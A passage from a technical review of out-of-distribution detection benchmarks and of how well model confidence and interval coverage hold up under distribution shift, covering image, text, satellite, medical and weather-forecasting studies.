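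Some techniques designed for other purposes helped. Training with AugMix, for example, raised ASH's near score on ImageNet from 78.2 to 82.2, the highest of any combination. Zhang and colleagues suggest that varied training images make a network rely less on superficial patterns that foreign images may share. Special training methods helped on CIFAR but generally not on ImageNet.

Training on foreign images helped mainly when they resembled the ones in the test. The best-known method of this kind, outlier exposure, trains a network to spread its probability evenly over all classes when it receives a foreign image. With CIFAR-100, it scored 88.3 on the near sets, compared with 81.1 for the maximum logit, but one of the two near sets was similar to the foreign images used in training. On the far sets it scored 81.4, lower than several methods that used no foreign images.

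### Full-spectrum detection, and what a detector should flag

Full-spectrum detection adds altered images of known classes to the images that should be accepted, so a detector can no longer score well by flagging anything that looks unusual. For example, it must accept a blurred photo of a dog but still reject an animal from an unknown class. For the altered images, Zhang and colleagues used 10,000 corrupted images from ImageNet-C, the cartoons and other renditions in ImageNet-R, and ImageNetV2.

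Most detectors lost more than ten points of AUROC on the near sets for ImageNet. The maximum-softmax baseline fell from 76.0 to 60.8. MOS, which sorts the classes into broader groups, lost the least, falling from 72.9 to 66.2. Zhang and colleagues conclude that existing detectors are sensitive to changes in style and to image damage, and tend to treat altered images as unknown. They object that a person sorting dogs from cars would not call a blurred dog unknown, and that a system that refuses flagged images throws away answers the classifier could have got right.

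The second objection holds only for images that the classifier gets right. In the full-spectrum test, the ordinary ResNet-50 classified 54 percent of the familiar images correctly, compared with 76 percent in the standard test. A detector with a perfect full-spectrum score would accept all the familiar images, including the 46 percent that the classifier mislabelled. A classifier that makes more mistakes on damaged images also ought to be less confident about them, so some of the baseline's loss may reflect appropriate caution that the full-spectrum score penalises.

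Suppose a classifier correctly labels 60 of 100 foggy photographs of dogs. Full-spectrum detection requires the detector to accept all 100, a very cautious designer might want it to flag all 100, and Guerin et al. would want it to flag only the 40 mistakes. The right choice depends on how the flags are used. A biologist looking for new species needs the detector to flag only new classes, while a hospital that sends flagged scans to a doctor needs it to flag likely mistakes, whatever their cause.

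Li and colleagues add a practical reason not to detect altered images from a classifier's outputs. Engineers design networks and choose training images so that the outputs stay the same when an object moves or the lighting changes. The better this works, the harder it is to detect those changes from the outputs.

### Known classes hidden among the foreign images

All of these scores depend on the foreign images containing no objects from the classes the model was trained on. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) looked for objects from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, including in the background, in 400 random images from each of the common out-of-distribution test sets for ImageNet. They excluded unclear images from the count.

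| Test set | Images showing a known class | Role in OpenOOD v1.5 for ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | None |
| Species | 57.0% | None |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | Near |
| Textures | 25.6% | Far |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | None |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | Far |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | Far |

In some cases the supposedly foreign class was a known one. For example, Places has a class "hayfield", and ImageNet has "hay". In other cases the class was foreign but the photograph also showed an object from a known class, such as a plane in a picture of the sky or a plate beside a table knife.

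Contamination makes every detector look worse than it is. A perfect detector that accepts 95 percent of familiar images would also accept 95 percent of the contaminated ones, so it would appear to wrongly accept about 19 percent of the foreign images on ImageNet-O and 57 percent on Places. If a share c of the foreign images is really familiar and indistinguishable from the rest of the familiar images, even a perfect detector has an AUROC of only 1 − c/2, or about 79 percent on SSB-hard. OpenOOD averages SSB-hard with NINCO, which has no known contamination, so the highest possible near score would be about 90 percent. The best reported score of 82.2 is therefore closer to the limit than it seems. This limit is approximate because OpenOOD uses 980 of SSB-hard's 1,000 classes.

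Test sets contaminated with images of known classes also penalise better models more. Bitterwolf and colleagues show a photograph of a flying fox with oranges behind it. A vision transformer confidently recognised the oranges, a known class, and this counted as a mistake. A weaker ResNet-50 guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and got credit for rejecting the image. After they removed the contaminated images from Places, the false acceptance rate fell by 19.6 percentage points for the maximum-softmax baseline and by 26.3 for the Mahalanobis distance, so contamination had hidden part of the difference between the two methods.

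The flying fox example also shows that the definition of a familiar image is open to dispute. Bitterwolf and colleagues count an image as familiar if it contains any known object. That suits a system that only has to name something in the picture correctly, but not a wildlife camera, where "orange" is not a useful label for a photograph of an unknown bat.

Their replacement, NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), has 5,879 images in 64 classes. They researched every class themselves and inspected every image, discarding any in which a known object was even partly visible. They argue that a program could not have done this, because it would already have to solve the problem the dataset poses. ImageNet-OOD, a later hand-checked set, has 31,807 images from 637 classes, according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025).

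### How filtering favours some detectors

Filtering can make contamination worse. ImageNet-O keeps images on which a ResNet-50 confidently predicts a known class, and the network may be confident because that class is in the picture. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate images contain a known object, and the network is confident about 30 of these and about 95 of the other 950. The filter keeps these 125 images, which raises the contaminated share from 5 to 24 percent, and the people who check the images have to find the 30 contaminated ones.

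The filter also selected images by their maximum-softmax score, so ImageNet-O is biased against that score when it is compared with others. An image can have high softmax confidence and still lie far from the training images in a network's internal features, so a distance-based detector may have an advantage simply because the images were not selected to defeat it. DenseNet-121's result shows that the difficulty carries over to other networks, but that test used the same score, so it does not address this bias. NINCO uses classes expected to be challenging, but its images were not selected by a detector's score.

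### What "unseen" means after training on web data

Hendrycks and colleagues advise against testing models trained on ImageNet-22K on ImageNet-O, because the test is trivial for a model that has trained on its foreign classes. A model trained on hundreds of millions of captioned web images has very probably seen *T. rex* too. For such a model, an "unseen" class is usually one missing from the list of permitted labels. If the model compares images with text, a developer can fix this by adding "*T. rex*" to the list.

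Exposure to a class does not guarantee detection, however. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that CLIP, a model trained on web images and their captions, performed worse on NINCO than ordinary ImageNet classifiers when it was used without further training. Pretraining on the full ImageNet collection did help, but they found that the gain was not substantially larger for the NINCO classes that the collection contains. The gain therefore seems more likely to come from better internal features than from familiarity with the test classes. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that DINOv2, which learned from a large image collection without labels, beat an ordinary classifier of the same design on every detection test, while CLIP was clearly better only on the far sets.

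### The argument that detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues think the detection methods have a more fundamental problem than the datasets do. A detector should identify inputs that come from a different distribution. Scores like maximum softmax instead measure how unsure the classifier is about which known label to assign, and scores like Mahalanobis distance measure how unusual the model's internal features are for an input. Neither is enough to determine whether the input comes from a different distribution, and Li and colleagues argue that no adjustment to the score can fix this.

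In one experiment, a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. Telling cats from airplanes and trucks doesn't require learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog, and the network's internal features for cats and dogs overlapped almost completely. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. In a larger example, one of the strongest detectors tested on NINCO accepted 98 percent of the Galápagos fur seals as known classes, and the classifier often labeled them sea lions. Yet a network trained with "fur seal" among its labels identified 92 percent of them correctly. The difference was visible in the photographs, but ordinary ImageNet training didn't require learning it.

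A classifier's confidence can be a misleading test for new classes, because the classifier may be unsure about a class it knows or confident about one it has never seen. Many ImageNet photographs show objects of several classes, so a classifier is rightly unsure which one to name. When Li and colleagues used confidence-based scores to separate such photographs from ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was only about 0.6. For the opposite error they used the "striped" class from Textures, on which these scores did no better than chance. This second result is weaker evidence, because Bitterwolf and colleagues had noted that the striped images often show zebras, an ImageNet class.

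Li and colleagues consider several possible remedies:

- **Ensembles.** With unlimited photographs of cats and dogs, the disagreement among the networks would vanish, but airplanes would still exist.
- **Outlier exposure.** It improved detection on most of their tests with unseen classes, but reduced accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than 10 percent.
- **An extra "none of these" class.** They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the foreign class. It then rejected bottles and cans, but not hamsters and mice.
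- **Larger models.** Even with the largest DINOv2 model, a simple classifier trained on both kinds of image could not fully separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD.

The point about ensembles holds for unlimited training data, but real training sets are finite, and ensembles beat single networks at detection in the tests by Hofman and colleagues. Li and colleagues call the largest model's remaining error irreducible for any method that uses the same features, but their classifier could draw only a flat boundary between the two groups. A curved boundary might separate more of the images.

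Another remedy is to model the familiar images directly and flag any input with low probability p(x). Li and colleagues reply that, by Bayes' rule, the chance of an input being foreign depends on the ratio p(x|foreign)/p(x), not on p(x) alone. Their example uses single numbers instead of images. Familiar and foreign values follow normal distributions around 0 and 2, respectively, both with standard deviation 1. Scoring each value by its true familiar probability flags −2 as readily as 2 and gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model that places the familiar values far below 0 flags larger numbers first and reaches 0.92, the best possible. If the foreign values lay around −2 instead, the same wrong model would score 0.08.

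The example supports their claim that a better model of familiar data can be a worse detector. It also counts against the alternative they recommend, estimating the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. That estimate requires some assumption about what foreign inputs are like, and an engineer who could list them in advance would have less need for a detector. A score can also be useful without estimating that probability, as long as it is usually higher for foreign inputs. ASH's 95.7 percent on the far sets is unlikely to be an accident. Their argument is strongest for near classes, where training may never have required the model to learn the features that distinguish them, and the benchmark results for those classes are consistent with it.

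### Testing for particular confusions

Because NINCO is divided into 64 classes, a developer can see which lookalikes a detector accepts, a detail that an average over all classes would hide. The same detector that accepted nearly all the fur seals accepted 84 percent of the doughnuts, which the classifier tended to confuse with bagels, and 73 percent of the chicken quesadillas, which it confused with burritos. Someone building a food-recognition app could use these results to decide which classes to add to the label list, since a few hundred labelled doughnut images may solve the problem more reliably than a better detector.

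Bitterwolf and colleagues also supply 17 sets of simple artificial images, such as the plain black, white or grey frames a camera might produce if it failed or its lens were covered. With one modern convolutional network, the Mahalanobis distance accepted all of these plain frames as familiar, while the maximum-softmax baseline rejected them all. With a pretrained vision transformer, the Mahalanobis distance rejected them all, and this combination also had the best average on NINCO. Good results on difficult photographs therefore do not guarantee good results on blank images, and an engineer has to test the exact pairing of network and detector on both.

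## What image and text classification tests show about confidence under shift

A classifier that loses accuracy in fog can still be useful if its confidence falls by the same amount. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues published what they believed was the first large comparison of how well different methods keep confidence in line with accuracy under distribution shift. They tested the methods on images, newsgroup posts and advertising records. Studies still use their results as a reference point.

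### The methods and the shifts

The comparison included an ordinary network, the same network with temperature scaling, and a deep ensemble of ten networks. The other four methods average over many versions of a single network:

- **Monte Carlo dropout.** Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step. Here it stays on during testing, and the method averages the predictions from many runs of the same input.
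- **Stochastic variational inference (SVI).** This Bayesian method replaces each weight with a normal distribution and learns its mean and width. It then averages predictions over weights drawn from these distributions.
- **Last-layer dropout and last-layer SVI.** These apply the same two ideas to the network's final layer only, so they cost little more than an ordinary network.

Monte Carlo dropout multiplies the computation as an ensemble does, but it stores only one network.

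To simulate shift, Ovadia and colleagues rotated handwritten digits from MNIST or slid them sideways. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they used 80 distortions (16 types at five intensities each) from Hendrycks and Dietterich's image-corruption program.

The advertising data, from the company Criteo, had 37 million records, each with 13 numbers and 26 categorical entries. The task was to predict whether a user would click on an advertisement. To create shift, Ovadia and colleagues replaced each categorical entry with a random new one, with a probability they raised in steps. This roughly imitates categories that appear and disappear over time, although real categories seldom change independently.

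For text, they trained a small recurrent network on posts from ten of 20 internet newsgroups and tested it on posts from the other ten. They called the test posts shifted data, but none of the network's ten labels is correct for them. The test can therefore show whether confidence falls on unseen classes, but not whether it matches accuracy on shifted text.

### Which methods held up

Every method became less accurate and worse calibrated as the shift grew. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) over all the distorted versions of each dataset.

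| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | Ad clicks, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.097 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.113 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.100 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.085 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 | 0.100 |
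| SVI | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – | 0.254 |
| Last-layer SVI | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 | 0.127 |

Temperature scaling reduced the median error on CIFAR-10 by 61 percent but the upper quartile by only 38 percent. On the advertising data, it made calibration worse. Good calibration on familiar test data is therefore weak evidence of good calibration after a shift.

For images, ensembles were the most accurate method and the most reliable, especially under severe damage. They also did best on the newsgroup posts. Their size alone does not explain this, because ordinary and dropout networks with twice as many filters did no better under medium or strong shift. Most of the benefit came from the first five networks, and adding more, up to 50, helped a little.

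The ensemble was not best on every measure. On the advertising data, its ECE was slightly worse than the ordinary network's, though its Brier score was better. Dropout had the best ECE there, and its Brier score was better than the ensemble's once more than 60 percent of the categories were random. On ImageNet, dropout had a much lower ECE than the ordinary network but a slightly worse median Brier score, so its better calibration did not make its predictions better overall.

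SVI was the least accurate method on ordinary MNIST digits, but under strong shift it had by far the best Brier score because it made fewer confident mistakes. To use it on CIFAR-10, Ovadia and colleagues had to redesign parts of the network and tune its starting values carefully. They found it difficult to get working on ImageNet or in the recurrent text network, and it performed badly on the advertising data. The order of the methods was otherwise mostly consistent across datasets, but a test on MNIST alone would have misleadingly made SVI look like the best method.

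They also ran a harder test, giving sequences from 60 classes of bacteria to a network trained on DNA from ten others. The ensemble again did best, but when known and unknown bacteria were mixed, fewer than 65 percent of its predictions with confidence of at least 0.9 were right.

### Why good calibration can disappear

Suppose a classifier gives confidence 0.8 to a set of clear and foggy photographs, and is right on 90 percent of the clear ones and 50 percent of the foggy ones. If three quarters of the photographs are clear, its accuracy is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8, so it is calibrated. If three quarters are foggy, its accuracy drops to 0.6 while its confidence stays at 0.8. Temperature scaling cannot fix this in advance, because the clean data contain no sign that the mixture will change.

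Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, state the general condition. Under covariate shift, a model's calibration stays the same if and only if, at every confidence level s,

E_{x∼P(x|s)} [ r(x) ] = E_{x∼Q(x|s)} [ r(x) ]

Here r(x) is the probability that the model's answer to x is right, and P and Q are the training and test distributions. The two sets of images can look entirely different as long as images given the same confidence are, on average, equally likely to be classified correctly in both sets. In the example, foggy photographs would do no harm if the classifier were right on 80 percent of each kind.

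Dong and colleagues turn this condition into a training method. An extra output layer estimates r(x), and a penalty applies whenever the average estimate at a given confidence differs between the training images and unlabelled images from the new source. They trained networks on ImageNet and tested them on the black-and-white drawings of ImageNet-Sketch. The table gives the ECE. PseudoCal, an earlier method, blends unlabelled images to create artificial test data. The last column gives the ECE that is achievable with labels for the sketches.

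| Network | No correction | Temperature scaling | PseudoCal | New method | With sketch labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 0.643 | 0.628 | 0.173 | 0.146 | 0.015 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.691 | 0.683 | 0.132 | 0.117 | 0.013 |
| ViT-L, a vision transformer | 0.558 | 0.537 | 0.157 | 0.129 | 0.015 |

Calibration errors are very large without correction, and temperature scaling barely reduces them. If a network is overconfident at every confidence level, its expected calibration error (ECE) equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so an ECE of 0.69 means that it is right at most 31 percent of the time.

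The results on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, are similar. Dong and colleagues trained three networks on each combination of three styles and tested them on the fourth. ECE ranged from 0.098 to 0.331 without correction, from 0.096 to 0.319 with temperature scaling and from 0.020 to 0.103 with the new method.

This approach suits a hospital that can collect unlabelled scans from a new machine before using a model on them. It doesn't help when the shift is unexpected. The extra layer also learns r(x) from labelled training images, so its estimates may be wrong on very different images. When networks trained on handwritten digits were tested on house numbers in photographs, their ECE was still between 0.215 and 0.384 with the new method.

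### Newer networks and satellite images

The networks in the 2019 comparison are small and old by current standards. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) compared many newer pretrained classifiers in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* and found that calibration worsened less under shift than in earlier generations, particularly in networks without convolutions. However, a recent test on satellite images shows that modern pretraining does not guarantee good calibration under every shift.

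Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared eight networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images with seven pretrained on ordinary photographs and a baseline with random filters. They left each network unchanged and trained a linear classifier on top, using four collections of labelled satellite and aerial images. They then added artificial clouds, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels.

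On clear images, the two groups of pretrained networks were about equally accurate, at 85 and 84 percent, and well calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.034 and 0.038. At the third cloud level, average accuracy over all 16 networks fell from 84 to 34 percent. ECE rose to 0.400 for the satellite group and 0.241 for the group pretrained on photographs. After temperature scaling, fitted on 400 clear images, it was 0.403 and 0.251. Heavy cloud can hide what an image shows, so the loss of accuracy may be unavoidable, but the networks' confidence on such images should then be low.

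The difference between the two groups appeared under all three kinds of damage. Lehmann and colleagues found that the internal features of the satellite-pretrained networks changed less when the images were damaged, which may be why the networks' confidence stayed high. They present this explanation only as a hypothesis, because the two groups also differ in architecture, size and training recipe.

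Networks that were better calibrated on clear images were barely more likely to be better calibrated on cloudy ones. The rank correlation between ECE on clear images and ECE at the third cloud level was 0.07, which means that about 53 percent of pairs of networks came in the same order, compared with 50 percent by chance. Withholding the least confident tenth of the answers improved accuracy less as the clouds thickened, and eventually hardly at all, because many of the wrong answers were confident.

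Ensembles also performed worse than the 2019 results suggest. For one satellite model, an ensemble reduced ECE by 0.026 at the third cloud level but increased it by 0.027 at the fifth. These results are consistent with those of Ovadia and colleagues because the two studies built their ensembles differently. Lehmann and colleagues trained five linear classifiers on the same unchanged features, so all five received the same misleading features for a cloudy image. In this respect, their ensemble is closer to the last-layer methods, which also did poorly in 2019, than to ten separately trained networks.

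### Bayesian methods that scale

Because full SVI was hard to train on large networks, researchers looked for Bayesian methods that needed less computation. One approach uses a Gaussian process as the network's last layer, which averages over many possible functions instead of fitting one. Ovadia and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 and found it no better than their other last-layer methods. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) added a constraint on the earlier layers so that dissimilar inputs stay apart in the network's internal features. This single network was competitive with deep ensembles on image and text tasks.

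Lehmann and colleagues tested a Gaussian process on unchanged pretrained features, without that constraint. It roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud at similar accuracy, but tripled it on clear images, from 0.036 to 0.108. A satellite operator who expected mostly clear skies would be worse off with this method. It is more useful where severe shift is common, or where a separate check can detect cloud first.

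### The diabetic-retinopathy benchmark

Tests on images damaged by an algorithm don't show whether these methods help with the shifts that a hospital encounters. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2021) addresses this question. The model has to decide from a photograph of the retina whether a patient has at least moderate diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness.

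The benchmark tests two kinds of shift. In the first, the model trains on photographs from the United States and is tested on photographs from India, where the patients and equipment differ. In the second, it trains on patients with no, mild or moderate disease and is tested on severe cases. Severe cases should be the easiest to recognise as disease, but the training data doesn't include their most advanced signs.

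The benchmark scores robustness and uncertainty together. The model refers its least certain cases to a doctor, and the score measures its performance on the remaining cases as it refers a larger share. As with the retention curves of Malinin and colleagues, both better diagnoses and better-chosen referrals improve the score.

### New classes for a model that reads labels

Developers often adapt CLIP and similar image-text models by prompt tuning, which leaves the model unchanged and learns a few artificial words to place before each class name. Developers can add the name of a class that was absent from tuning to the list of possible labels, so images of that class still have a correct label and the model's confidence can still be compared with its accuracy.

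Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, tuned CLIP only on "base" classes and tested it on both base and new classes from 11 datasets. The tuned models tended to be underconfident on base classes and overconfident on new ones. Temperature scaling with one constant can't correct both, because a constant that raises confidence on the base classes also raises it on the new ones.

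The effect of temperature scaling depended on the tuning method. With MaPLe, it reduced average ECE on base classes from 0.032 to 0.029 but increased it on new classes from 0.058 to 0.073. With CoOp, it reduced ECE on both, although ECE on new classes remained high at 0.095. CLIP without tuning had an ECE of 0.044 on new classes. Sharifdeen and colleagues propose penalties that keep the tuned class descriptions statistically close to the originals. These lowered ECE on new classes to 0.042 and 0.048 for the two methods, about the same as without tuning.

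### How researchers create shift in text

Replacing a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so researchers usually create shift in text by pairing existing datasets for the same task. The second dataset may come from a new domain, such as tweets instead of product reviews, use another dialect, date from a later period, or come from annotators with different instructions. This last kind of shift is hard to interpret because if annotators define "toxic" differently, for example, the correct labels change along with the texts, so it is partly concept shift.

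Two suites collect such pairs. *GLUE-X* (2022) takes models trained on the tasks of GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests, and evaluates them on other datasets for the same tasks. *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced BOSS, which has five tasks, each with one training dataset and three shifted test sets. In the sentiment task, for example, a model is trained on Amazon reviews and tested on texts that include tweets and sentences about films. Like WILDS, both suites measure predictive performance but not calibration.

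*Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020) tested the confidence of two pretrained language models on three pairs of datasets, covering logical inference between sentences, paraphrases and everyday reasoning. The pretrained models were better calibrated on new domains than older designs were. Temperature scaling further improved calibration on familiar data, while training towards less certain labels helped on new domains.

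### Harder questions or shifted ones

A more recent test uses multiple-choice questions, a form of classification because the model picks from a fixed list. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama3-8B, a small open language model from 2024, on the easier part of ARC, a set of school science questions, and then tested it on three other question sets. Their method keeps the model's predictions during training close to those from an early stage, when they found calibration was best.

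| Test questions | Accuracy, ordinary training | ECE, ordinary training | ECE, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (same source as training) | 92.8% | 0.065 | 0.017 |
| SciQ (science) | 92.4% | 0.067 | 0.025 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 79.8% | 0.183 | 0.093 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 72.1% | 0.254 | 0.125 |

If the ordinary model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, or about 99 percent on ARC-Easy and 97 percent on CommonsenseQA. Accuracy fell by 21 points, but confidence fell by only about two.

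It is less clear that shift caused the problem. Xie and colleagues also trained the model on ARC-Challenge itself, and its ECE there was 0.172, almost as high as the 0.183 after training on ARC-Easy. With ordinary training, harder questions therefore seem to explain most of the increase on ARC-Challenge. With the new method, the ECE was 0.036 after training on ARC-Challenge and 0.093 after training on ARC-Easy, so the change of dataset mattered more. A benchmark that reports only the result on a second dataset can't separate the effect of harder questions from the effect of changing datasets.

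Calibration is also harder to measure when people disagree about the correct answer. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) scored models against the full spread of human answers instead of the majority label. For CIFAR-10 images, fitting the temperature on majority labels rather than the human answers worsened Brier scores by only 0.002 to 0.003. For ambiguous pairs of sentences, where people judged whether one follows from the other, it worsened them by 0.045 to 0.134. The models were weak, with accuracy between 50 and 75 percent, and fitting on human answers had an advantage because it used half of the same ambiguous collection. Even so, a text model can look well calibrated against majority labels when its confidence doesn't reflect real disagreement among readers.

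### How broad the evidence is

Temperature scaling has failed under strong shift in tests on blurred photographs, sketches, random advertising categories and cloudy satellite images, with networks ranging from 2015 designs to recent pretrained ones. Engineers should therefore not rely on a confidence correction fitted only on familiar data. They should check calibration on some labelled examples from the new setting before using confidence to decide which cases a person reviews.

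The advantage of deep ensembles is less general. The most detailed evidence for it in image classification comes from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images corrupted by algorithms, and papers on new methods still use this kind of data. Xie and colleagues, for example, use the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for their image tests under shift. A method could do well on these datasets because it suits noise and blur, and nobody would notice until it was used in a new hospital or region. Tests on other data often don't measure confidence. Lehmann and colleagues examined 152 papers on satellite-image models and found none that reported calibration, and two benchmarks built to test the robustness of such models score only accuracy.

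There is even less evidence for text. Pretrained classifiers clearly can stay confident while their accuracy falls, but few tests separate the effect of a new domain from that of harder questions or different annotators. The largest suites already contain the texts and correct labels needed to study this. To add calibration and ranking scores, researchers would only need to save each model's probabilities along with its answers.

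## Tables, sensor readings and molecules

A model that forecasts tomorrow's temperature or the power a ship's engine will need takes a row of measurements and predicts a number, so it has no class probabilities to express its confidence. Some models instead output a variance around the predicted value. Others output an interval that should contain the true value with a fixed probability, often 90 percent.

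### Interval coverage and CRPS

Interval coverage is the share of true values that fall inside the stated intervals:

coverage = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ L(xᵢ) ≤ yᵢ ≤ U(xᵢ) ]

Here yᵢ is the true value for input xᵢ, L and U are the lower and upper ends of the predicted interval, and the bracket equals 1 if yᵢ lies between them and 0 otherwise. For example, a model might forecast 10 °C with a 90 percent interval from 7.5 to 12.5 °C. If the true temperature falls inside the interval for 90 of 100 such forecasts in a familiar climate but only 70 of 100 in a colder one, the miss rate has risen from the stated 10 percent to 30 percent.

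If errors follow a normal distribution and the stated variance stays the same, a 59 percent rise in the typical error is enough to reduce coverage from 90 to 70 percent.

A useless model can have perfect coverage, just as it can have a perfect expected calibration error. If the temperature in a town is between −5 and 25 °C on nine days in ten, a model that always predicts that range has perfect coverage for 90% intervals. Researchers therefore also report the average width of the intervals.

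The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) combines the two concerns in one number:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ ( F(z) − 1[z ≥ y] )² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature is at most z. A perfect forecast would put all its probability on the true value, so F would jump from 0 to 1 there. The score measures how far F departs from that step, in degrees, and lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, and for a single-number forecast it equals the absolute error.

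Suppose two forecasts are normal distributions centred on 10 °C, with standard deviations of 2 and 4 degrees. If the true temperature is 10 °C, the narrow forecast scores 0.47 and the wide one 0.93, where lower is better. If it is 16 °C, the narrow forecast scores 4.87 and the wide one 3.98. The wide forecast scores slightly worse on ordinary days but better when the temperature is far from the forecast centre.

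### Whether intervals keep their coverage

Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023) tested coverage directly in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* They assembled eight datasets in which a network predicts one number from a small image, and compared five common methods, including ensembles and conformal prediction. Before testing, they adjusted each method's intervals to cover exactly 90 percent of the validation data.

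Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval from past errors. A developer runs a trained model on held-out examples and finds the size that 90 percent of its errors stay below. If that is 2.5 degrees, every later forecast gets an interval of 2.5 degrees on either side. The method guarantees that, on average, at least 90 percent of the intervals contain the true value, provided that the new data and the held-out examples are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Distribution shift breaks that condition, so the guarantee no longer applies.

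Without shift, all five methods covered almost exactly 90 percent. The table shows what happened on six of the shifted datasets.

| Number to predict | Training images | Test images | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells in an artificial microscope image | 50 to 150 cells | 1 to 200 cells | About 59% for an ensemble |
| Volume of the heart's left ventricle | End of contraction | Just before contraction | 60–80% |
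| Pixels showing cell nuclei | Two tissue collections | A third, from another institution | 55–70% for most methods |
| Pixels showing a skin lesion | Austria | Australia | About 82% at best |
| Pixels showing buildings | Two American cities | A more rural part of Europe | About 81% at best |
| Wealth index from satellite images | Some African countries | Other African countries | 82–89% |

No method reached 90 percent coverage on any of the six datasets of real images. Conformal prediction also lost coverage, and Gustafsson and colleagues warn that the method's guarantee may give users a false sense of security.

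Some of these shifts are harsher than most users would meet. A network trained on counts of at most 150 cells has no basis for predicting a count of 198, and the heart task also trains on small volumes and tests on large ones. The tests across hospitals and countries are closer to ordinary use, and in those tests the loss of coverage ranged from slight to severe.

They also let the network refuse unfamiliar images. A statistical model of the network's internal features gave each image a density, and the network answered only if the density was high enough. On the artificial cell images, this raised the coverage of a single network from about 54 to 89 percent, but the network answered for only 54 percent of the images. On the heart images it refused 29 percent, and coverage rose only from 73 to 75 percent, apparently because the refused images were not the ones whose intervals missed the true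 value. Good results on artificial shift were again a poor guide to results on real shift.

This benchmark tests uncertainty but not robustness, because it reports the size of prediction errors only for validation images. Its inputs are images, and the closest equivalents for tables are the weather and shipping tasks of the Shifts project.

### Forecasting weather in an unfamiliar climate

The weather table of Malinin and colleagues has 10 million rows covering one year from September 2018. Of its 129 columns, 123 hold weather-station measurements and the outputs of physical forecast models, four give the time, place and climate type, and two hold the values to predict, air temperature and precipitation class.

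The split is by season and climate. Training rows come from tropical, dry and mild temperate regions between September and early April. The unshifted test rows come from the same regions and months. The shifted test rows come from snowy and polar regions between mid-May and early July.

The baseline models are gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard method for tabular data. Each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Malinin and colleagues trained ten models with the CatBoost software, using different random seeds, and averaged their predictions. Each model predicts a mean and a variance for temperature. The table gives accuracy for precipitation and root mean squared error (RMSE) for temperature, which weights large errors more heavily than an ordinary average does.

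| | Familiar rows | Shifted rows |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature RMSE, single model | 1.60 °C | 2.60 °C |
| Temperature RMSE, ensemble of ten | 1.52 °C | 2.37 °C |
| Precipitation accuracy, single model | 66.7% | 44.5% |
| Precipitation accuracy, ensemble of ten | 68.2% | 46.7% |
| Precipitation accuracy, always the commonest class | 37.9% | 30.0% |

The last row shows that the mix of precipitation classes also changed, so there is some label shift as well as a change in climate. Even allowing for that, the ensemble's lead over the simplest possible guess fell from 30 points to 17.

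The temperature error rose by 56 percent. If the errors were normally distributed and the models had not increased their predicted variance, 90 percent intervals would have covered about 71 percent of the shifted rows. Malinin and colleagues did not report coverage but used retention curves, which depend only on the order of the uncertainties.

Lakara and colleagues compared stated uncertainties with actual errors on the same task. They grouped predictions by stated variance, then calculated the gap between the typical error and the typical stated uncertainty in each group, as a fraction of the stated uncertainty. This fraction averaged 1.08 for the ensemble and 3.55 for a single model. It can't exceed 1 in a group where the stated uncertainty is too large, so the ensemble's typical error must have been more than twice its stated uncertainty in some groups. If errors were twice the stated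 uncertainty everywhere, a 90 percent interval would cover only about 59 percent of true values.

### Finding errors and finding unfamiliar weather

As mentioned earlier, total uncertainty was better for finding errors on this task, and knowledge uncertainty was better for detecting shift. For an ensemble of M models, the total variance of a forecast is

total variance = (1/M) Σₘ σₘ² + (1/M) Σₘ (μₘ − μ̄)²

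where μₘ and σₘ² are the mean and variance from model m, and μ̄ is the average of the means. The left-hand sum is the noise that the models expect in the weather (data uncertainty). The right-hand sum is their disagreement (knowledge uncertainty).

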